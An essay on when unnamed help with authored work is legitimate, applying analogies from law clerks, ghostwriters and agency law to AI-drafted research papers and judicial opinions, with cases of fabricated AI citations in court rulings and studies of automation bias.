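At least five Chinese journals issued AI rules in the first half of August 2026. In a China Youth Daily commentary on the rules, Zhang (2026) argues that a byline is about responsibility, not honour or ranking. That is a good reason to keep AI off the byline, but it doesn't explain why authors should disclose AI's help. If a byline meant only responsibility, a researcher could sign for a model's work without disclosing it, as a judge does for a clerk's.

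Anwar, a research consultant writing on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, calls undisclosed drafting by AI a new form of ghost authorship. When editors discover a human ghostwriter, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, suggests adding the missing author to the byline. Editors can't do this for an AI model, so disclosure is the only remedy. Anwar's comparison is fair about credit, but the Wyeth papers were worse than most undisclosed AI drafts because the hidden writer worked for a company with a drug to sell. An AI draft would raise the same problem if such a company chose the model's instructions and sources.

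Journals disagree about how much help authors should disclose. Stanford Law Review's *AI Policy* (2026) requires authors to disclose AI use that significantly affected a submission's substance, originality or reliability, but not minor copy-editing or help with finding sources. The Harvard Journal of Law & Technology allows AI at any stage but expects authors to disclose every use, including copy-editing, in the title-page footnote. Stanford's rule is closer to what readers need to know, though authors may understate how significant their AI use was. Harvard's is easier to follow, but if every author used AI to fix punctuation, readers would soon stop looking at the footnotes.

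Heaton (2026), in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, reports that 74% of researchers in a recent survey were unclear about when to disclose AI use, which led Oxford University Press to revise its guidelines. Springer Nature updated its policy in September and now focuses less on whether authors used AI than on how they used it and what the risks were. According to Feng (2026) in China Science Daily, the publisher regards language polishing as fairly low-risk and expects more oversight and openness when AI helps to interpret results. It still forbids uses meant to replace accountable human judgement, such as having AI generate a paper's conclusions or conduct peer review.

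### The spanning-tree paper

On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The new algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. Researchers already had a randomised method that was this fast, and a non-random one that was slower by a factor that grows extremely slowly with the size of the network. Closing this gap had been a major open problem for decades.

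In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the paper's statement about AI, in which its three authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They then carefully verified the work before simplifying and clarifying it.

Without this statement, other researchers would have credited Khanna, Putterman and Song with an insight that had escaped the whole field, including Aaronson's wife, who had spent about two years on the problem. A hiring committee might have acted on that mistake. The theorem would have been just as true, and the three researchers could have defended it just as well. Because any expert can check a proof, the statement matters mainly for credit and much less for reliability. Readers of an experiment or a literature review depend more on disclosure, since they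 can't easily repeat the work. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developments up to June, found that AI could often produce plausible results faster than it could show them to be correct.

Other computer scientists' statements from the same month divide the work in different ways. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) credits Claude Opus 5.5 with discovering the initial algorithm, which the authors then simplified. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) reports that its author proved a special case himself and gave the proof to GPT-6 Astra, which extended it to networks in general. It also credits a colleague with telling him about a method that he later asked the model to try. *Designing Information in a Forest* (2026) says that its authors wrote all their own proofs and didn't copy "even a single AI-generated sentence", but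 that AI saved them time by confirming that one approach was a dead end. Such statements also protect the humans' credit, now that readers might otherwise suspect a model of having done everything.

If a person had supplied the main ideas of the spanning-tree paper, she would have had the best claim to authorship, and people who only checked and tidied her proof might just have been thanked. When an AI supplies the ideas, the people who check the proof are the authors and the AI is acknowledged, because only those people can answer for the result. The three names on the paper therefore mean roughly what a judge's name means on an opinion her clerk drafted, except that these authors disclosed the help they received.

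## What conditions make unnamed help legitimate?

A judge's name on an opinion that her clerk drafted seldom wrongs anyone. An academic's name on a review that Wyeth's hired writers drafted misled the doctors who read it. Seven conditions explain most of the difference, and they fit the other human cases fairly well too:

- The audience knows that principals of this kind use assistants.
- The audience relies on the principal's endorsement and not on origination.
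- The principal makes the decision.
- The principal can review the work, and does.
- The assistant owes duties to the principal.
- Someone can reconstruct what happened if anyone challenges the work.
- Someone who can suffer a sanction answers for the result.

People can allow for help they know about, but only if knowing about it changes what they infer from the name on a piece of work. Teachers know about essay mills, businesses that write students' essays for money, but a bought essay still misleads a teacher because she takes the student's name on it to mean that the student wrote it.

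The principal has to make the decision herself, because people will take her name on the work to mean that she did. She also has to review the work, which takes competence as well as time, because deciding who wins a case, as a judge does, is different from choosing the reasons for the ruling.

The assistant's duties matter because even a competent reader will struggle to notice what a drafter left out. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent must act loyally, follow lawful instructions and keep the principal's confidences. An agent also may not act for the other side in the same dealings unless the principal knows the facts and consents. An academic who knew that Wyeth was paying the ghostwriter could consent to that, but his readers could not because nobody had told them about the payment.

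Records let outsiders check afterwards whether the principal did her part. Linzer could trace the *Carolene Products* footnote because the drafts and letters survive. An AI model can leave a fuller record than a clerk, but an opposing party may not get to see it. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* describes two federal rulings from February 2026. A New York judge refused to let a defendant shield his exchanges with Claude about his defence, while a Michigan judge protected a self-represented plaintiff's ChatGPT records.

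Outsiders can rarely tell whether a principal reviewed a draft or how loyal her assistant was. The prospect of a sanction gives the principal a reason to be careful even when nobody is checking.

### What agency law adds

Several of these conditions have counterparts in the law of agency, the most useful of which is *ratification*. Suppose a bakery's assistant orders a van without permission. The owner may refuse it, but if she adopts the order, the law treats it as though she had authorised it from the start. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Ratification* that the owner's consent has no effect unless she knows all the material facts, and that she must consent to something specific.

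In a Colorado case, a lawyer settled an injured motorist's claim for $25,000 without the client's permission, cashed the cheque and ran off with the money. The client recovered the same sum from the state bar's client protection fund. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking this money. The court wouldn't assume so, because nothing he had signed indicated that he was adopting the settlement. Likewise, a judge who approves a result hasn't approved the reasoning behind it unless she knows what that reasoning is.

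Most legal systems stop a principal from ratifying only the parts of a deal she likes. If an assistant lies about a bakery's finances to get a good price on a van, and the owner adopts the deal, she also takes on the consequences of the lie. Under the same rule, an author who accepts praise for a ghostwritten memoir would also have to accept blame for its mistakes.

DeMott compares the right to ratify to an option, because the principal can wait to see whether the deal turns out well while the other side doesn't know whether it will stand. A politician gains a similar advantage if he waits for the public's reaction before deciding whether to accept an aide's post as his own. The person who delegates should therefore endorse the work before others rely on it.

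An employer, by contrast, can be liable without knowing about the wrongdoing. Under the Restatement, an employer is liable if the employee did wrong while carrying out assigned work or doing something else under the employer's control, but not if the employee was acting independently and didn't intend to serve the employer at all. This is a sensible way to decide who pays, since the employer could have supervised the employee more closely, but a firm can be liable for its driver's crash without having endorsed it.

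A person must do some acts herself. Under the Restatement, an agent's performance of a nondelegable act doesn't count as the principal's. Sworn testimony is a clear example. A lawyer may draft a witness's statement, but only the witness can swear to it, because the court wants to learn what she knows and will punish her if she lies. Legislatures can also require that a particular person perform an act, as the UK Supreme Court held that Parliament had done with internment orders.

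*In re Jayson Eric Smith*, a 2013 case in the Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, concerned Barbara Arthur, a lawyer who had served a suspension but couldn't yet file papers in that court. She prepared bankruptcy petitions for two clients and had them file as though they had no lawyer. On one petition she removed her name and added a statement that the debtor had no attorney. Arthur devised the falsehood, but the clients signed it under penalty of perjury. A trustee in the case argued that a false oath could have prevented their debts from being cancelled.

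### Signing without reading

A lease normally binds a tenant who signed it without reading it. Similarly, although a principal must normally know the material facts to ratify an act, she can also ratify it if she knows that she lacks those facts and goes ahead anyway. The Ninth Circuit's *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds* (2019) applied this to an owner of student loans whose contractor had hired debt collectors. Audits had warned the owner that collectors were phoning borrowers on numbers they had never agreed to be called on, but the owner kept accepting the payments. Two of the three judges thought a jury could find that the owner had ratified the calls, either because it knew about them or through "willful ignorance". The court's standard jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, is stricter and requires full knowledge of all relevant events.

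A judge who signs a draft without reading it knows that she doesn't know what it says. Strictly speaking, she isn't ratifying anything, because the draft has no legal force until she signs it. Her signature is her own act, and the opinion takes effect whether or not she has read it.

Rules like these are fair to outsiders because they stop a principal from enjoying the benefits of careless delegation and then pleading ignorance when it goes wrong. But they don't make it acceptable to sign without reading. Although a landlord gets the commitment to pay rent that he wanted even if the tenant never read the lease, the losing side in a lawsuit wanted a judge to consider its arguments, and holding her to the opinion afterwards doesn't mean she considered them.

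The Law for Lawyers Today, a legal ethics blog, describes a lawyer who let a brief written by his client be filed under his own name. He apologised for his "grave errors of judgment", and the court ordered him to pay the defendants' legal fees and double costs. Although he answered for the brief about as fully as anyone can, that did not make it true that a lawyer had stood behind its arguments, as his signature implied.

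The rule about material facts suggests that a principal should at least know anything in the work that might have changed her decision, though she needn't check every small detail. English courts require something close to this of a minister's briefing.

### Court papers by an unnamed lawyer

Americans who can't afford a lawyer for a whole case sometimes pay one to write a single complaint or motion, which they then sign and file themselves. Courts call people without lawyers *pro se* litigants and read their papers generously.

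Many federal judges have objected to lawyers secretly ghostwriting for litigants. *Ghosting* (Goldschmidt, 2018) traces the objections to a 1970 New York case about a man who had brought more than 30 lawsuits with a ghostwriter's help. The judge complained that an unseen attorney could attack other lawyers "without showing his face", and compared this to hit-and-run tactics. The next year, a federal appeals court in Boston objected that ghostwriters were escaping the rule that a lawyer who signs a court paper vouches that there are good grounds for it. In 1994, a Colorado judge added that litigants with secret help get leniency meant for people who have no help.

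In 1978, the American Bar Association's ethics committee called extensive undisclosed help improper. It reversed its position in Formal Opinion 07-446, *Undisclosed Legal Assistance to Pro Se Litigants* (2007). The committee reasoned that a judge will recognize good legal help in a filing and see no need for leniency, while bad help gives the litigant no advantage. A lawyer who says nothing to the court has made no false statement to it, and may owe the client confidentiality. The rules on signatures apply only to lawyers who sign. But the opinion doesn't cover courts whose own rules require disclosure, and it treats a client's false claim to have had no help as dishonesty by the lawyer if it can be attributed to them.

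Goldschmidt's agreement with the committee isn't independent support, because the committee took the argument that a lawyer's help is evident from the document itself from an article he published in 2002. He also collected 179 court opinions that discuss ghostwriting. Courts opposed it in 53% of them and expressed no view in 36%. Those figures probably overstate the hostility, since a judge who doesn't mind ghostwriting has little reason to write about it. State rules were also divided, with eighteen jurisdictions letting the lawyer remain anonymous and nine requiring her name.

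The Second Circuit's *In re Fengling Liu* (2011) departed from the other federal appeals courts. Liu, an immigration lawyer, had drafted simple petitions so that her clients wouldn't miss a 30-day deadline. The court reprimanded her for other failings but not for this, partly because no rule required her to disclose that she had drafted them. The court also noted that a judge who doesn't know which lawyer wrote a paper can't tell whether a connection to that lawyer disqualifies her from the case, a problem the bar association had not discussed.

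In Arthur's case, the Tennessee court rejected, at least for bankruptcy, the bar association's view that a lawyer's hidden help is immaterial. Federal law regulates what bankruptcy lawyers promise and charge, so the court needs to know whether a debtor has one. A petition also consists largely of short answers and figures, so a lawyer's skill doesn't show in it. And because the court believed Arthur's clients had no lawyer, it sent a warning about missing documents to one of them, Jayson Smith, instead of to her. He would have lost his case if the court had enforced its deadline promptly. The judge relied partly on *2007-F-153* (2007), an ethics opinion from the Tennessee Board of Professional Responsibility that the board now lists as vacated, but her points about bankruptcy don't depend on it.

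AI has since weakened the argument that good help is evident from the filing itself. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in two large categories of federal case. He looked for stylistic signs of AI drafting and subtracted the rate at which the same signs appeared in complaints written before ChatGPT. By this measure, AI helped write about 13.9% of the recent complaints that didn't use a court's standard form. The flagged complaints cited much more law than the others, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, against 53.6% of the rest, and the plaintiffs who filed them won no more often. The higher dismissal rate may only mean that people with weak claims are more likely to use AI. Still, a judge can't safely infer from a page of citations that a lawyer was involved, and a judge who does may withhold leniency from someone who needs it. AI has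 done less to weaken the committee's claim that bad help gives no advantage.

The committee's position is reasonable for a single complaint. Judges know about the practice, the client decides whether to sue, and the lawyer owes the client duties of competence and confidentiality. The court mainly needs the client to vouch for the facts, and cares little who wrote the complaint. But the client usually can't review the legal argument, which is why he wanted a lawyer. If the argument is frivolous, the court may sanction the client, even though he was the person least able to know.

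Goldschmidt replies that courts can punish anyone responsible for a bad filing, whether or not that person signed it. But courts must first find out who was responsible, and when the help came from AI, there may be no one to find except the litigant. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* cites a database listing at least 24 American litigants without lawyers who have had to pay sanctions since mid-2023 in cases where they used AI.

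Some bar committees have recommended the line "Prepared with the assistance of counsel", which would address most of the worry about leniency without naming the lawyer. The judge should also be able to get the name when she needs it to check for conflicts or impose a sanction. Goldschmidt would first require the opponent to show specific harm, but that is hard to do without knowing who the lawyer is.

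### Which conditions can replace others?

Unnamed help with work that other people depend on is legitimate only if it meets three conditions. The audience must not be relying on the principal to have produced the work personally, unless the document itself discloses the help. Someone entitled to make the decision must make it. And someone who can be penalized must answer for the result. The person who decides is usually the principal, but under the Carltona principle an official may lawfully decide in a minister's place.

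The other conditions can partly replace one another. If the public doesn't know about the practice, disclosing the help in the document can make up for that. A judge with a careful, loyal clerk can check fewer citations herself, although whoever makes the decision must still know the material facts. Records matter less when outsiders can test the work directly, as they can with a mathematical proof.

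The table assumes ordinary practice in each field and work that doesn't name the assistant. The medical column describes the Wyeth articles. Research assistants get a mixed score on endorsement because readers also use papers to assign credit. Goldschmidt, who wants lawyers to be free to stay unnamed, thanks by name the three students who helped collect his data. The essay mill meets several conditions but still fails because the teacher relies on the student having originated the work.

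| Condition | Law clerk | Speechwriter | Civil servant | Research assistant | Medical ghostwriter | Essay mill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience knows of the practice | Lawyers do, litigants may not | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Endorsement is enough | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Principal decides | Yes | Yes | No, the official lawfully does | Yes | Within the company's limits | Only whether to submit |
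| Principal reviews the work | Varies | Usually | Rarely | Usually | Varies | Varies |
| Assistant owes the principal duties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, they run to the company | Only a seller's |
| Someone can reconstruct events | Partly | Partly | Usually | Usually | Only through a lawsuit | Rarely |
| Someone sanctionable answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seldom in practice | Yes, if caught |

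## What has happened as judges use AI for work that clerks do?

Law clerks meet most of these conditions when the judge reviews their drafts. Some judges and clerks now use AI models for part of that work, so even the judge may not know that an AI model helped with a draft.

The best figures for the federal courts come from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025 they emailed a survey to 502 of 1,738 serving judges, chosen at random in proportion to each type of court, and 112 (22.3%) replied. Of those who replied, just over 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Only six appeals judges replied, so the results are weak evidence about appeals courts. Judges with strong views about AI may also have been more likely to reply.

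The judges' answers were somewhat inconsistent. On one question, 38.4% reported never using any of the listed tools at work, but on a later one 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen judges reported using a tool and then said they didn't use AI, perhaps because they don't think of a search feature inside a familiar legal database as AI. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, while only two of 110 judges used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions.

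Judges know less about their staff's use of AI than about their own. About 40% of the judges surveyed said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, but a few wrote that they didn't know whether their staff used it. A fifth formally prohibited it, and about a quarter had no official policy. One judge described a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. The AI's memo cited 11 cases, 10 of which were fake.

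Use has probably grown since then. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) reports that judges are adopting AI faster than courts are training them, and that three judges have founded a Judicial AI Consortium to fill the gap. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes another survey, for which the National Center for State Courts deliberately chose judges who were early adopters. All of them used generative AI, and they found it most helpful for administrative work, such as planning events and drafting speeches.

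### An AI tool and an intern

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, is a founder of the consortium and one of the survey's authors. He tried out AI on a case challenging a Texas election law and published the results as *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025). The trial had produced testimony from about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript.

Rodriguez had an intern summarise how curbside voting works for people who can't easily enter a polling place, using one witness's testimony from one day. An AI tool called Merlin answered a similar question within seconds, drawing on several witnesses. Rodriguez thought the intern's summary was more focused and would have been more useful to paste into an opinion. Merlin's was more general, but it linked each statement to the transcript, so he used it to find the evidence.

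This was one example, and the two tasks weren't the same. Rodriguez also doesn't discuss a difference in what the summaries include. The intern's summary ends with the fact that the process may take upwards of 45 minutes. Merlin's omits the delay but includes testimony that curbside voting is as secure as voting indoors. In a case about access to the ballot, the delay could easily be the more important fact, and a judge who read only Merlin's summary wouldn't have known to look for it.

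Rodriguez then tested Merlin's drafting. He had already published his ruling on part of the law that restricted paid canvassing around mail-in ballots, and he kept that ruling out of Merlin's files. Merlin, which then ran on the now outdated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 12 pages, but only two or three were relevant. It discussed other parts of the law and parties who had left the case. He suspected it had picked the plaintiffs' legal standard simply because they had filed more briefs.

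A longer and more specific prompt worked much better, and Rodriguez called the ten pages of factual findings it produced impressive. But the prompt asked for conclusions "showing how" the restriction "has limited" the plaintiffs' free speech, so a draft that followed it could hardly have found for the state. Rodriguez acknowledges that he had to put some of his own judgments into the prompt. This did no harm, because he had already decided the case. If a judge worded the request that way before making up her mind, the draft would cite support for a conclusion she had only assumed.

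Rodriguez didn't use AI to draft anything he filed, but he told Bloomberg Government that AI could have cut the time to a ruling from ten months to two (*Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, 2025). Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California, already uses AI for first drafts of orders.

### Drafting in ten steps

In *AI in Chambers* (2025), Scott Schlegel, a state appeals judge in Louisiana and another founder of the consortium, recommends a ten-phase procedure to other judges. In the first phase, the judge or her staff must not use AI at all while they read the briefs and the record, do some legal research and settle the direction of the analysis. AI then writes a neutral bench memo without conclusions. To test whether it has understood the case, they ask it for the best argument in favour of the lower court's ruling and then the best one against it. They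 also keep notes on its mistakes.

The AI drafts a ruling only after the court has taken a position. The sample prompt specifies which side wins and leaves a blank for the reasons. With further prompts, the AI matches the draft's tone to the judge's earlier rulings and looks for errors. People then check every citation and confirm that the record supports every factual statement. The last two phases are a monthly review of how well the process is working and a shared library of useful prompts.

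This is close to how an editing judge works with a clerk. It keeps the decision with the court and is stricter than many judges are with their clerks' drafts. It also partly addresses the problem in Rodriguez's second prompt, because the judge studies the case before she gives the AI her conclusion.

The procedure is weaker at catching a bad reason. A clerk who spots a flaw while drafting can tell the judge, but an AI model told to affirm for a stated reason may just write the most convincing version of that reason. Schlegel has the AI check the draft's logic, but it would be better to ask it directly, before it starts writing, whether the reason fails. None of the ten phases involves telling the parties that the court used AI.

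### Two withdrawn rulings

Two federal trial judges had to withdraw rulings in July 2025 after their staff used AI without enough care. One of them, Julien Neals of New Jersey, had issued an opinion in June that contained made-up citations, in a case involving the drug company CorMedix.

Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July against a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and universities. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and relied on declarations from four people who may not exist. It also attributed to the law four quoted phrases that do not appear in it, including "critical race theory".

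The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate's court took the order off the public docket and replaced it with a corrected version dated 20 July, according to Robinson. When the state asked the court to restore the original to the record, the court refused and called the errors "clerical", without mentioning AI.

Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges in October to ask what had happened. Their replies appear in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*. Neals explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone. This broke both his chambers' policy and the law school's.

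Wingate replied that a clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant". He said his drafts normally went through several levels of review, including citation checks, but that staff had mistakenly put this one on the docket before any review.

Both judges promised changes. Bloomberg Government reports that Neals banned his staff from using AI for research and drafting, although he said chambers policy had already prohibited it. Wingate adopted a new plan for handling draft opinions and blamed "a lapse in human oversight".

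### The appeals court's rebuke

Wingate had meanwhile replaced the restraining order with a longer-lasting injunction, and Mississippi appealed. At the hearing, a judge asked whether the appeals court could be confident that the made-up citations hadn't swayed Wingate's decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. Wingate's account of the clerk's mistake didn't settle that question. The fabrications might have mattered a great deal if he had relied on the draft to learn the facts, but they might have made no difference if he had decided the case himself and the clerk had only written it up.

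On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court cancelled the injunction and gave the case to another judge. Judge Jerry Smith wrote that Judge Henry Wingate had issued "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications", as Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. One of the other two judges joined the whole opinion, while Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which ordered the result. The court didn't decide whether the Mississippi law was constitutional, and the state can enforce it while the case continues.

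The corrected restraining order also cited a case that doesn't exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. The news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation in July 2025, but it remained in the order when the appeal was heard. Whoever corrected the order evidently fixed the errors the state had listed but didn't look up every case.

Several of the usual restraints on clerks failed. In Neals's chambers, the intern ignored a direct prohibition on using AI and hid its use from the judge, who could no more allow for it than the public could. Nobody caught the fabrications before the opinion came out. In Wingate's chambers, the draft went out without any review, and his explanation leaves it unclear whether he knew at the time that Perplexity had been used.

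A judge who checks a careful clerk's draft lightly assumes that the clerk has read the cases it cites. If the clerk has handed the research to an AI model, that assumption may be false, and the clerk's earlier work is a poor guide to the new draft.

The most effective check came from the opposing lawyers, who spotted Wingate's errors within two days. Because they had attached the original order to a later motion, the appeals court could still read it. Smith wrote that the court was "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" to have that copy. But any lawyer would notice that a ruling named the wrong plaintiffs, and slight misdescriptions of real cases would have been much harder to catch.

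The appeals court took the case away from Wingate but imposed no other sanction, though the public rebuke surely hurt his reputation after 41 years as a judge. Lawyers who file invented citations can face fines. The practical harm fell mostly on the teachers, students and organisations who had sued, since they lost their injunction.

### Do judges have to disclose their use of AI?

The Administrative Office of the US Courts issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025, the same month both judges withdrew their rulings. According to a summary its director, Robert Conrad, gave Grassley, the guidance cautions judges and staff against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. It also recommends that they independently verify everything AI produces and reminds them that they are accountable for work done with its help. The passages The Volokh Conspiracy quotes include no duty to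 tell the parties about AI use, and no nationwide rule appears to impose one. The courts declined to share the guidance with Bloomberg Government, so outsiders couldn't check a judge's conduct against the full text.

Judges in England and Wales don't generally have to disclose their use of AI. Under guidance the judiciary first issued in December 2023, they are personally responsible for material produced in their names, but they don't generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. A few months earlier, Lord Justice Colin Birss had volunteered that he once asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the paragraph in a judgment. He called the tool "jolly useful" and said he already knew what the answer should be, so he was well placed to spot a mistake. Quebec's guidelines forbid using AI to draft a judgment's reasons, so they would presumably have ruled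 this out.

Judges don't have to disclose what their clerks draft, and both approaches treat AI in much the same way. It may be right not to tell the public, but judges have a stronger claim to know when their staff use AI. A judge can't decide how carefully to check a draft unless she knows how her staff wrote it. One of the judges in Jaitley and colleagues' survey allows AI only "with disclosure and permission", and Rodriguez makes his staff clear new tools with him first. Such rules take almost no effort and reveal none of the court's deliberations. They wouldn't have stopped an intern who was already breaking a ban, although people may find it easier to admit to using AI where the judge permits some of it.

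### Do the objections to AI apply equally to clerks?

Arthur Gilbert, a retired California appeals judge, asked ChatGPT for two paragraphs in his own style, thought them "not bad", and wrote a column about his horror. Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, replied that all his objections applied equally to clerks and staff attorneys. In *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* (McCormack, 2026), she argues that courts have relied for over a century on assistants who draft work for judges to review, revise and sign, and that objecting to AI doing this work is a matter of taste because the judge still decides. Michigan's Supreme Court began using an AI tool for judges, Learned Hand, in 2025, and Los Angeles County's trial court announced in March 2026 that it would also use it.

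McCormack's best point is about delay. She describes a single mother whose motion has sat in a pile for 14 months and a defendant who has waited two years because nobody has time to read his motion. For them, the alternative to an AI-assisted ruling may be no ruling. She says Gilbert had clerks and time, which many trial judges lack.

She also claims that nobody has ever called clerks' drafting an abdication of judicial authority, but Judge Kozinski and other critics have described it in much the same way. Treating AI and clerks as equivalent can therefore support an argument against relying on clerks as well as one for using AI. The legal scholar Bridget Dooling argues that officials have a "duty to reason" that limits delegation to both people and machines.

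A different reply is that a well-written opinion used to be evidence that somebody had thought about the case. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, compare it to a good exam answer, from which a teacher infers that the student understands the subject. This inference fails with AI, which can produce a persuasive opinion without doing the legal reasoning that the opinion describes. They argue that the reasoning matters for its own sake. A correct proof is still a proof if it came to a mathematician in a dream, but a judge's decision is no longer legitimate if she writes a flawless opinion and then reveals that her pet octopus chose the winner.

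They wrote before McCormack's column, but their argument helps to answer it. When a clerk drafts a good opinion, readers can infer that a trained lawyer worked through the problem, even if the judge did not, but they can't infer this from an AI draft. This is a much stronger objection to signing an AI draft unread than to Schlegel's procedure, in which people study the case before the AI does and check its work afterwards.

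Grimmelman and colleagues also show that AI's answers can depend on trivial differences in wording. A judge had consulted AI models about the meaning of "landscaping", which was at issue in an insurance dispute. Grimmelman and colleagues put his questions to an old OpenAI model 1,000 times, and it answered "yes" about twice as often as "no". When they asked more casually, "whats landscaping mean?", it answered "no" six times as often as "yes". Newer models may well be more consistent, and a model that can supply the main ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm is doing more than imitating the style of an argument. A judge would still be wise to ask her question in several ways, since she may not notice that her phrasing favoured one side.

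Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, agrees with McCormack that judges already put their names to text that others wrote, which he calls "ratified rationalizations". But he doubts that AI will take over the clerk's job and leave everything else unchanged, because hiring clerks itself changed how courts work. At the Supreme Court, clerks and computers helped make opinions longer, with more citations.

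The most important change Re expects is that reasons will take much less time to write. Courts now decide many cases in a line or two because writing reasons takes time. AI could supply an explanation for each of those rulings, in language the losing party understands. Re points out that the explanation might have nothing to do with why the judge ruled as she did. Someone who receives a bare "denied" at least knows that the court has given no reasons. McCormack's comparison is least convincing here, because no clerk could have written reasons for so many decisions that nobody had reasoned through.

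Re also thinks readers may stop caring about judicial reasoning once they know that AI can write a convincing opinion for either side. They would then look to other signs, such as who the judge is or how commentators they trust view the result. He suggests that some courts may ban AI writing tools to keep the authority that comes from authorship, and compares this to the way people still admire chess grandmasters even though computers can beat them. The analogy is flawed because judges who let clerks draft their opinions already claim more authorship than they have earned, whereas grandmasters play their own moves in public.

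## Can the person who signs check what an AI has drafted?

The case for AI drafting in court assumes that somebody checks the draft. McCormack's judge reviews and revises before she signs, and Schlegel's procedure has people confirm every citation. Without that check, the comparison with clerks fails, because a principal who can't tell whether a draft is sound endorses it blindly. But people mostly use assistants to save time, and checking reduces the time saved.

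### Forty citations

Suppose an AI model drafts a brief with 40 citations, and each has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that none is false is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so the chance that at least one is false is about 55%.

The lawyer who will sign the brief checks five of its 40 citations at random and fixes any that are wrong. Each of the other 35 still has a 2% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one of them is false is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%. At six minutes per citation, the check takes half an hour and barely reduces the risk. Checking all 40 would take four hours, which may be most of the time she hoped to save.

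A small sample is more likely to expose a draft with many false citations than one with few. Five checks would find at least one false citation about 83% of the time if 30% of the citations were false, but less than 10% of the time if 2% were. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower the 55%, but the lawyer doesn't know where the cluster is.

How much to check depends on the tool. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) advises students to verify every reference from a general chatbot, but only a 25% sample when a tool extracts information from papers it has indexed. In the example, checking ten citations would still leave about a 45% chance that a false one remains. If the tool got only one citation in a thousand wrong, that chance would be about 3%. The advice therefore depends on the student knowing the tool's error rate. Legal research tools also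 look up documents before answering, yet UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found they gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may do better, but a lawyer shouldn't assume that checking a sample is enough just because a tool looks things up.

Six minutes is also only enough to confirm that a case exists and supports the point. The lawyer would have to redo much of the research to discover that the draft left out a case that supports the other side.

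### How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Even people with time to check may not check carefully enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the machine didn't flag.

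In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult advice from GPT-4o, a model now long out of date, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, this group's first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for physicians who saw the unaltered advice. If the errors lowered accuracy only on the three cases that contained them, this group's accuracy on those cases must have been nearly 30 points below the other group's.

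Automation bias may not explain the whole gap. The physicians who got wrong advice on three cases also went without correct advice, and the trial had no group working without AI, so some of them may have failed cases they would have failed alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline without AI. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice pushed their accuracy below that baseline. The article also reports that people defer more as an output gets harder to check, which is when a reviewer's own judgement matters most.

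Experience helps reviewers catch an AI's mistakes, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

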